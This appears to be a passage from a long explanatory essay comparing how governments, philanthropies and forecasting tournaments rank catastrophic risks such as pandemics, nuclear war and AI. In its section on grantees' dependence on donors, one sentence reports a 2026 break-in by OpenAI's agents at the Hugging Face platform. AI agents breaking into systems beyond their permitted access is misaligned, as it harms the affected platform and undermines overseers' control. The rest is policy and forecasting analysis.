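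The government was slower to accept the Academy's most radical proposal, to stop using likelihood as the main basis for priorities. The Academy argued that nobody can estimate likelihood with equal confidence for every risk. A long record of floods supports a good estimate, but an estimate for attacks or unprecedented events may be little more than a guess. The Academy suggested plotting impact against preparedness, so that the most urgent risks would be those that would do great harm and that the country was least ready for.

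The proposal would move threat B from the top left-hand corner to near the top of the list. It would also raise every other frightening scenario, including those a thousand times less likely than B, so planners would still need some estimate of likelihood to choose between them. The proposal is more useful as a second test, since a risk that is both severe and neglected deserves a closer look even when its likelihood is in doubt.

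Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published its own review shortly before the 2020 register came out. One of the centre's concerns, according to Resilience First (2021), a British business network, was that risks were judged by their likelihood over one year. Emerging risks are unlikely to strike in any particular year, so they may get less attention than they deserve. Another concern was that the department that owns a risk decides what counts as a "reasonable" worst case. That department would also have to prepare for the scenario it writes, so it has some incentive to choose a disaster it can manage.

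In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, welcomed the register's longer window but objected that AI was missing from the acute risks and that the pandemic scenario still depended on figures from a 2011 influenza plan. Government advisers had said in 2018 that they could not rule out a fatality rate above 2.5%. The think tank also wanted officials to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years and to include extreme ones.

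| Criticism | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| One-year likelihoods neglect emerging risks | Two years for malicious risks, five for others |
| Chronic and acute risks don't belong on one matrix | Separate Chronic Risks Analysis, without scores |
| One scenario per risk is too few | Extra scenarios for some risks |
| A fixed two-year cycle is too rigid | Officials update individual risks as evidence changes |
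| Departments need more outside challenge | Expert panels with independent chairs |
| The pandemic scenario assumes influenza | An unknown pathogen; planning covers five routes of transmission |
| Likelihood should not drive priorities | Likelihood is still one of the two axes |
| AI is missing from the acute risks | AI is still a chronic risk, though officials consider its effect on acute ones |

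The government made these changes partly in response to its reviewers and partly because of Covid-19 and the public inquiry that followed. Most of the changes improve how officials describe risks already on the list. They do less for threats that are too distant, extreme or unfamiliar to be included.

### The largest risks

In their 2022 preprint, *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, Boyd and Wilson criticised national risk assessments mainly for leaving out almost all of the largest risks, but also for hiding the assumptions behind their rankings. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the final version in 2023.

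To test the assumptions behind national risk assessments, one study ranked six invented risks by expected deaths, then varied the time horizon (one year or fifty), the discount rate (zero or 3%), the scenario's severity and the decision rule. The order changed in seven of the eight analyses. In one comparison, two risks looked equally urgent on a matrix although one had twenty times as many expected deaths. Because the risks were invented, the results can't show how often real rankings would change. They do show that a government has to settle these questions before it can rank anything, and few governments ask the public about them.

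Boyd and Wilson also examined five real national assessments and found hardly any global catastrophic or existential risks in them. They argued that a lack of concern for future generations can't justify these omissions. They estimated that several existential risks have a higher expected death toll than all the usual natural hazards combined, even when counting only people alive today and looking only one year ahead.

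Toby Ord's estimate of the total existential risk this century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. If every existential catastrophe killed everybody in Britain, the expected toll would be about 125,000 deaths a year. Even if Ord's estimate were a thousand times too high, the toll would be 125, slightly more than for threat A. But his estimate is a personal judgement, and not every existential catastrophe would kill everybody. A planner who applied the kind of adjustment that Karnofsky recommended could reduce the figure much further. This rough calculation is enough to show that existential risks deserve assessment, but not that they belong at the top.

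Boyd and Wilson would replace the matrix with a list ordered by expected harm, using an openly agreed scenario, time horizon and discount rate. Unequal risks would no longer share a square. But the ranking would depend heavily on the least reliable estimates, and Kaplan and Garrick's objection to comparing averages would apply to it.

Preparing for the common consequences of listed threats also helps with unlisted threats of a similar size, so British officials could argue that their register, as a planning tool, doesn't need to include those. That argument doesn't hold for much larger threats. Plans for replacing a region's food supplies will be useful after many kinds of disruption, but they won't feed the country if harvests fail around the world for several years.

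### Other European assessments

Countries that use similar methods can reach very different answers, and one country's answer can change greatly within a few years. Boyd and Wilson cite Kevin Kohler, who studied nine national assessments and found that Switzerland put the yearly chance of a particular severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. The estimate fell because the Swiss had adopted a mathematical analysis under which intense storms become less likely as time passes since the last one. Later evidence from tree rings suggested that large storms might be more common after all. On the British five-year scale, the 2015 estimate would score 4 and the 2020 estimate 2. Britain currently gives severe space weather a 4.

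Estimates for volcanoes differ even more. Switzerland put the chance of an eruption affecting the country at 1 in 70,000, while Britain put it between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. Both figures could be right, because the countries are in different places and considered different kinds of damage. But Boyd and Wilson point out that neither assessment mentioned the roughly 1 in 625 yearly chance of an eruption elsewhere as large as Mount Tambora's in 1815, which could damage harvests everywhere. The chance of such an eruption is less than 1% over five years and nearly 5% over thirty.

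Norway's assessment came closer to including such an event. It stated in one sentence that a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss what this would do to the rest of the world. A food crisis that began abroad could kill more of a country's citizens than any risk on its list, but national assessments naturally start with damage at home, and officials may not feel responsible for a volcano in Indonesia.

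Most assessments also underestimated how bad a pandemic could be. According to Kohler, Covid-19 exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of them, although it killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had impact categories that went roughly that high, and even there, anything worse than Covid-19 would have received the same rating. When Boyd and Wilson used the Swiss method in a workshop on how nuclear war would affect a country not involved in the fighting, they found the top categories far too low.

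The European Commission recommends that countries assess any risk that could cost more than 0.6% of national income, however rare, and look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. If countries followed this recommendation strictly, their assessments would expand to include every global catastrophic risk that could plausibly occur within that period.

### The American assessment of 2024

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. It also requires plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Willis and colleagues at RAND carried out the first assessment, published in 2024.

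They covered six threats, compared with Britain's 95, and judged the quality of the evidence for each one alongside the risk itself.

| Threat | What is known about likelihood | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Very low; astronomers track most of the largest asteroids | Objects that nobody has yet found |
| Supervolcanoes | About 1 in 15,000 a year | When and where the next one will erupt |
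| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Very little experience from which to estimate |
| Severe pandemics | Natural ones are becoming more frequent | Laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Severe climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Tipping points |
| AI | No figure | How the technology will develop and what people will do with it |

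Congress had asked for separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Willis and colleagues gave figures where they could find credible ones but did not rank the six threats by probability. Estimates for nuclear war, for example, vary too widely to give it a clear rank. A risk of 80% over the century, spread evenly, is about 1.6% a year, or nearly 8% over five years. The published estimates would therefore cover every likelihood score from 1 to 4 on the British scale, and the position of a single dot would depend mainly on whose estimate officials chose.

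Without a ranking, anyone who has to divide money among the six threats must guess the likelihoods alone, perhaps less carefully than RAND's specialists would have. Willis and colleagues instead recommended matching the response to the state of the evidence, with agencies writing detailed plans where the evidence is adequate. In planetary defence, for example, astronomers know roughly how many large asteroids there are and can follow their orbits, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a small one by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it. Officials can therefore decide which telescopes to build and which missions to keep ready.

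Willis and colleagues recommended federally funded research where more study could settle important questions. Engineered pathogens are a good candidate, because scientists can investigate how hard the pathogens are to make and how well different defences would work. Research cannot remove all uncertainty, especially when the danger depends on decisions people have not yet made. For these cases, Willis and colleagues advised plans that agencies can adjust as events unfold. For AI, an agency might decide in advance which new capabilities or accidents would lead it to tighten its rules.

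Under this approach, the government responds differently to a threat when the evidence is weak, but keeps it on the list. Threat B would qualify for research now, ten years before it becomes possible, but would not enter the British register for at least another five years. Threat A would not qualify for the American assessment, because a disaster that kills 1,000 people is far too small to set back civilisation.

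The American law requires a new assessment only once every ten years. That may be often enough for supervolcanoes, but an assessment of AI can be out of date within months. British officials can update their assessment of an individual risk whenever they learn something new, though this helps only with the risks they have decided to score.

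## What grant records show about philanthropic priorities

Foundations, unlike governments, can choose which threats to ignore, so their grants can reveal a lot about their priorities. The best-documented case is Coefficient Giving, which has publicly explained its grantmaking for more than a decade. It began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later became Open Philanthropy, and took its present name in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving funds both bed nets against malaria, a present threat, and research on catastrophes caused by AI, a speculative one.

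### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a three-part test for choosing what to work on. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and attention other people give it. Tractability is how much progress extra funding could bring. Tuberculosis, for example, is more neglected than cancer, because cancer kills about eight times as many people but attracts about 100 times as much research money.

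Coefficient treats the three criteria as rough guides to cost-effectiveness. One common way to make them exact is to multiply three ratios:

good done per extra pound = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra pound)

The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose the world spends £100 million a year on threat A and £1 million on threat B, and that 1% more money would cut A's death toll by 0.2% but B's by only 0.02%. An extra £10,000 would then save 0.002 expected lives a year if spent on A. If spent on B, it would save 0.2, using the central guess for B and ignoring the ten-year delay. The money saves 100 times as many lives on B because B is ten times as large and a hundred times as neglected, though ten times as hard to reduce. At the lowest guess for B, it would save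 the same number on either threat.

Imminence and evidence both affect the result, although none of the three criteria is about either. In his 2014 review *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger argued that governments and insurers tend to neglect improbable catastrophes, partly because many of the people who would benefit from prevention haven't been born. Distance in time can therefore raise a threat's score. Weak evidence lowers the score, mainly through tractability, because a funder would struggle to know whether its grants were reducing the risk.

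Coefficient now gives much more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to predict. The change favours speculative threats, since they tend to score highest on importance and lowest on tractability.

### GiveWell's demand for evidence

GiveWell mostly recommends health programmes whose effects researchers have measured. One gives infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic that reduced child deaths by about 14% in a large randomised trial. In its 2025 reporting year, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries and estimates that they will save 86,000 lives, or about one for every $5,000 (GiveWell, 2026).

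Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) measures how much a demand for evidence matters. The two organisations estimated the cost-effectiveness of a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient's estimates for GiveWell's grants were only 11% higher than GiveWell's on average. Its estimates for Coefficient's grants, many of which pay for policy work and scientific research, were 27% higher than GiveWell's in 2022 and about three times as high in 2025.

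Different researchers examined different grants in the two years, so the gap's growth may mean little. But a threefold disagreement is enough to reverse many rankings, and this one arose between two organisations that share a history and much of their method. GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons because estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. The gap would probably be wider for a threat like B, where even the size of the danger is a guess.

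### The rankings of 2014 and 2015

Berger's review compared the risks that might deserve a new programme. He thought human-caused threats were more worrying than natural ones, partly because humanity has survived natural threats for so long and has no such record with new technologies. If our species had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance of lasting 300,000 years. He noted that this reasoning is open to question, since only survivors can make the calculation.

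| Risk | Position in 2014 | Position in 2015 | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | First | First | Covers both natural outbreaks and engineered pathogens |
| Geoengineering | Second | Second tier | Only about $10 million a year for research worldwide |
| AI | Third, with doubts | Second tier | Experts' opinions |
| Geomagnetic storms | Below the leading three | Second tier, awaiting a study | Conflicting claims about the damage |
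| Nuclear weapons | Below the leading three | Not a listed priority | Other foundations already gave tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Asteroids and volcanoes | Below the leading three | Not a listed priority | Low probability; nobody can prevent an eruption |

Biosecurity ranked first because it was a strong choice for addressing both current and future threats. Natural pandemics were the greatest current danger, and new biotechnology might create a worse one later. The US government spent about $5 billion on the field in 2012, but foundations gave very little, so a new funder might influence how the government spent its much larger sum. In the 2015 review, Open Philanthropy added that work is easier to sustain when people can verify its benefits soon, though such work may drift away from the larger, later danger.

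AI was the most disputed choice. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, but he found no rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern. Holden Karnofsky rated AI higher than Berger did, although his own 2011 formula shrinks large claims that have weak support. In a note attached to the review, he argued that the stakes justified some work even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference. He also guessed that so few people were preparing because they had not looked into the question, rather than because they had good reason to think preparation could wait.

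A neglected field may be full of cheap opportunities, or it may be neglected because competent people have concluded that there is nothing useful to do. A funder who counts neglectedness in a cause's favour therefore needs another way to tell which is true.

In October 2014, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) named only biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders and described AI as still under investigation. AI became a higher priority after a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. A subsequent open letter convinced Open Philanthropy that a wide range of experts thought preparatory research worthwhile. The letter was evidence of what specialists believed, not of how likely a disaster was. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research, which made the field less neglected and left Open Philanthropy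 unsure how much it should add.

Geomagnetic storms rose in priority for a different reason. One consultant had warned of a blackout lasting years, while in another model about a tenth of Americans might lose power for between two weeks and two years. Open Philanthropy paid for a study to find out which was right before it funded anything else. This approach fits Askell's argument about the value of information.

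### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving doesn't require strong evidence before making a grant. In *Hits-Based Giving*, it values equally a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. It expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

The case for philanthropic risk-taking rests partly on past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded the work behind the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment largely shunned it. Foundations can also take risks that a government would struggle to defend to voters, and ideas with strong evidence and obvious appeal probably have funding already.

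These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Coefficient found them by searching for successes. Knowing whether risky grants pay off on average would also require counting the failures, which fewer people write about. Coefficient does name some of its own failures. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique that could suppress malarial mosquitoes, have advanced the science but haven't yet saved lives. Its grantees lobbied for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19, but most of the proposed funding didn't pass. The foundation also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which it accepts as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases.

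Even an honest record takes a long time to become informative. If each risky grant has a 10% chance of success, ten grants will all fail about 35% of the time, so a funder could go for years without learning whether 10% was a fair estimate. Coefficient compares its approach to venture capital, but investors eventually find out which companies made money, while nobody would notice if a grant prevented an engineered pandemic. Results are easier to judge when they are visible, as they were with the polio vaccine.

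### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving practises worldview diversification, dividing its money between several broad sets of beliefs about what matters and how to do good. Without this, a foundation that always chose the grants it estimated would do the most good might end up giving everything to one cause. *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: one centred on global health and wellbeing, one on global catastrophic risks, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization* summarises a 2018 plan to give each worldview a share of the capital, which would then be divided among that worldview's causes.

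*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) begins with the case against splitting money between causes. GiveWell estimated at the time that bed nets could save a year of human life for about $100. Karnofsky's rough figures for campaigns to free hens from cages came to one year of hen life for every cent. Someone who values the two kinds of year equally should think the campaigns 10,000 times better than bed nets, someone who values a hen's year at a hundredth of a person's should think them 100 times better, and someone who gives hens no weight should think them worthless. The two causes are unlikely to be close in value, so a funder that splits its money between them is probably giving much of it to something far worse than its best option.

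Karnofsky's main reply relied on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one is five times as good as each of the others, and giving any of them ten times as much money only doubles what it achieves. If a tenth of the budget does one unit of good in an ordinary worldview, an even split does 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting everything into the best one does 10. On these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Many people who care mainly about the distant future think their cause's advantage is far larger than that, and Karnofsky accepted that his argument would not persuade them.

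He also imagined people with different values agreeing on rules before any of them knew who would be rich. They might decide that whoever became rich should spend some of the money on what mattered most to each of the others. He roughly estimated that the rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and everyone else would gain much more.

In its current account, Coefficient relies more on the philosophical claim that there is no common scale for comparing these outlooks. It admits that this claim is controversial and that it has no formula for setting each outlook's share of funding. Malaria and AI do not have to compete directly, and the split between them depends partly on how credible the foundation's leaders find each outlook. A larger share of grants for AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean Coefficient considers AI the larger threat.

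### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. The best available breakdown combines the letter with figures from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) and the foundation's announcements about GiveWell. The 2024 total is calculated from the growth rate, and the 2025 figure for GiveWell is a third of a three-year commitment.

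| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All giving | About $650 million | Over $1 billion | About $2 billion expected |
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | About $100 million planned | $1 billion promised; $373 million granted by 30 November |

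AI and biosecurity together received about 30% of the money in 2024 and about 40% in 2025. The remaining 60% in 2025 covered global health, science, farm animals, housing and economic growth. The 2026 figures from Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and from the foundation are inconsistent. The amounts for AI, biosecurity and GiveWell alone add up to more than the expected total, probably because some figures include promised grants and others only grants already made.

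AI ranked a doubtful third in 2014, behind biosecurity, but received more than five times as much money as biosecurity in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* does not include geoengineering or geomagnetic storms among the established programmes it describes. Biosecurity funding has also moved towards speculative threats. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* emphasises mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and viruses engineered with AI tools.

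Berger, now the chief executive, wrote in the 2025 letter that he had at first doubted whether AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He kept expecting AI progress to slow, but each year it didn't. The September post gives shorter forecast timelines as one reason for the increase. A team created in 2025 works only on what to do if AI transforms the world within a few years, the early scenario that Cotton-Barratt thought people might neglect.

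### The $1 billion for GiveWell

In December 2025, Coefficient set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which it expected to be a little over a tenth of its giving that year. On 23 July 2026 it raised the total to $1 billion, adding $825 million. The money comes from Good Ventures and pays for grants to other charities that GiveWell recommends, though people commonly describe it as a gift to GiveWell.

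Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to a forecast that far more money for global health will arrive in the next few years. If so, lives are cheaper to save now than they will be when many funders are competing for the same projects, and spending now also gives charities time to grow. To spend faster, Coefficient doubled the maximum its health grants will pay for a year of healthy life, to $100.

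AI was a secondary reason the foundation spent more on malaria. If AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that fewer people need aid, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. The foundation's expectations about AI also led it to spend more on AI safety.

Observers disagreed about Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell. Some thought the money would do more good against AI or biological risks, although Coefficient was increasing its spending on those too. Others feared that one evaluator's blind spots would affect all of global health. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed where other donors should now give, since both organisations had lowered their standards for grants. Coefficient agreed that an extra dollar would achieve less than before but urged donors not to make too much of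 this. GiveWell said in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that its grants might approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, compared with $418 million in 2025.

Coefficient had called the increase a one-off surge. Four months later, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient would give another $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria that GiveWell will distribute itself. The total for 2026 to 2028 is $4.5 billion. Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the health portfolio, disagree about part of the reasoning. Berger thinks that safe, well-evidenced grants have some extra value as diversification, while Reid thinks the comparison of costs and benefits already accounts for that value.

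### Funders that reason differently

Most large health foundations choose a field first and rank problems within it. Wellcome, a British foundation, funds basic research and work on infectious disease, mental health and the effects of climate change on health. Work on engineered pathogens could qualify under infectious disease, but Wellcome does not have to weigh that risk against the risk of an AI catastrophe.

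The Gates Foundation, which according to Berger spent about ten times as much as Coefficient in 2025, concentrates on diseases and poverty that already do measurable harm. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reported that it will also spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI as a tool for health workers, farmers and teachers. A database that labelled grants only as "AI" would group this spending against present threats with Coefficient's grants, which pay people to guard against AI itself.

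A threat can lose funding without becoming less dangerous. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons, announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants. Outside evaluators had found no clear path to its ambitious goal of reducing the world's stocks of material usable in bombs, which is a judgement about tractability. But Berger had ranked nuclear risk lower in 2014 partly because other foundations were already funding work on it, so MacArthur's exit weakened his case for passing over the field.

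### What the records leave out

Grant records show what funders chose to pay for, which is often more informative than what they call important. But grant sizes depend on more than priorities. Bed nets for a whole country are expensive, while a promising research field may have only a few dozen people to fund. Coefficient Giving's largest grant so far provided $212 million of a $276 million programme for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its first grant to MATS, now a leading training programme for AI safety researchers, was $250,000, because the programme was then a student side project. Grants also depend on whether a funder has enough staff to make them. Coefficient employees explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when they fail to hire someone, millions of dollars may sit in an account for another year.

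The records are also incomplete. Open Philanthropy warned that its database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally omits grants funded by other donors. *Historical EA funding data* is an independent tally of giving by funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. It at first found that their giving had been falling since 2022, but its author withdrew that conclusion after readers pointed out missing data, including as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

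Even complete grant records couldn't show whether a funder chose well. Berger told Smith that the early bets on AI had "aged really well". AI has advanced as his colleagues expected, which supports their decision to take it seriously. To show that the grants were the best use of the money, he would also need to know how much they reduced the danger and what the same sum would have achieved elsewhere.

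A dominant funder makes this harder to judge because it helps create the experts whose opinions it later relies on. When Berger's team looked for people who compared catastrophic risks in 2014, most of those it found had ties to effective altruism, as GiveWell did. Coefficient has since paid to train many AI safety researchers. They may be right that the field matters, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with no connection to the funder.

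Grantees can also become dependent on donors. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger said that this kind of organisation would not exist without philanthropy. More donors may soon arrive, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of the expected money depends on the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Funding for scrutinising AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

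## How experts rank catastrophic risks in surveys and forecasts

Speculative threats have no past cases to count, so people who rank them often ask experts. To learn which threats the experts consider more dangerous, they have to ask each one for probabilities. The open letter that helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give AI a higher priority, for example, did not show whether its signatories considered AI more dangerous than nuclear war.

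### The Oxford survey and Ord's estimates

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk answered an informal questionnaire about disasters that might strike before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
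| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents ranked the risks differently depending on how many deaths a disaster had to cause to count. They considered war and natural pandemics, which are present threats, most likely to kill at least a million people, but ranked AI and nanotechnology weapons, which are speculative, as the most likely causes of extinction. They thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill at least a million people, but only one-fortieth as likely to kill everybody.

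Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey put the total risk of extinction before 2100 at 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom warned against relying on the results, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place in the survey, but they are not among the six threats that RAND assessed for the US government in 2024. These weapons could still appear before 2100, but a funder who followed the 2008 ranking would have treated them as seriously as AI.

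In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural pandemics. He counted extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes.

Ord could estimate natural risks from how long our species has survived, but he started his AI estimate from a common view among researchers that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. His 10% estimate for AI therefore implies roughly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive, a figure that rests on his own judgement. He warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could put engineered pandemics above AI, but could not put nuclear war above either.

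Both sources give much higher estimates for human-made risks than for natural ones. The gap may be real, but uneven evidence probably widens it, because humanity's long survival limits how high estimates of natural risks can plausibly be, but not estimates of human-made risks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried to get better estimates by paying people to be accurate and having them argue with one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events. Most of the experts worked on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

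The tournament ran from June to October. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and later debated in mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers.

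The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table breaks down the superforecasters' answers by cause, using figures from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

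| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

Here too, the worst threat depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. By 2100, nuclear weapons rank first for catastrophe and AI ranks first for extinction. The time horizon matters as much. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2100.

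The two groups differed most over AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure, and a 3% chance of extinction, about eight times theirs.

The two groups disagreed much less about where to spend money. In surveys before and after the tournament, both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. When asked in the later survey how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI. They seem to have thought nuclear war was the larger problem but AI was more neglected. A funder could therefore accept their low estimate of the risk from AI and still direct the next grant there.

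### Why four months of argument changed few minds

The groups ended the tournament almost as far apart as they began. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that supports their existing views, and do so more freely when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

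The format probably contributed. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement said they communicated in writing with mostly anonymous teammates, who could take more than a week to reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

The organisers tried again in the spring of 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would narrow the gap, but expected the best one to narrow it by only about one point. They were closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm at some time in the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Part of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm, though the thousand-year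 question also covered less extreme outcomes than extinction.

Reciprocal scoring did not settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, which seems to favour the superforecasters. But superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

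### How the forecasts compared with events

By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
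|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with similar results, in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters at first underestimated progress. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

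The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured from the air, the experts by more. A tendency to expect fast technological change would explain the experts' results on both subjects.

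Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so the results give little reason to trust one group's extinction estimate over the other's.

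The surprises about AI matter to the dispute because faster progress should make both groups more worried. After the tournament, the organisers asked what the chance of extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AI able to replace human labour cheaply) arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even if the two groups agreed about the speed of progress, the experts would still put the risk six times as high.

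The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts did over nine months, after which the two groups' forecasts were nearly identical. Watching AI improve seems to have changed the superforecasters' forecasts more than debate did.

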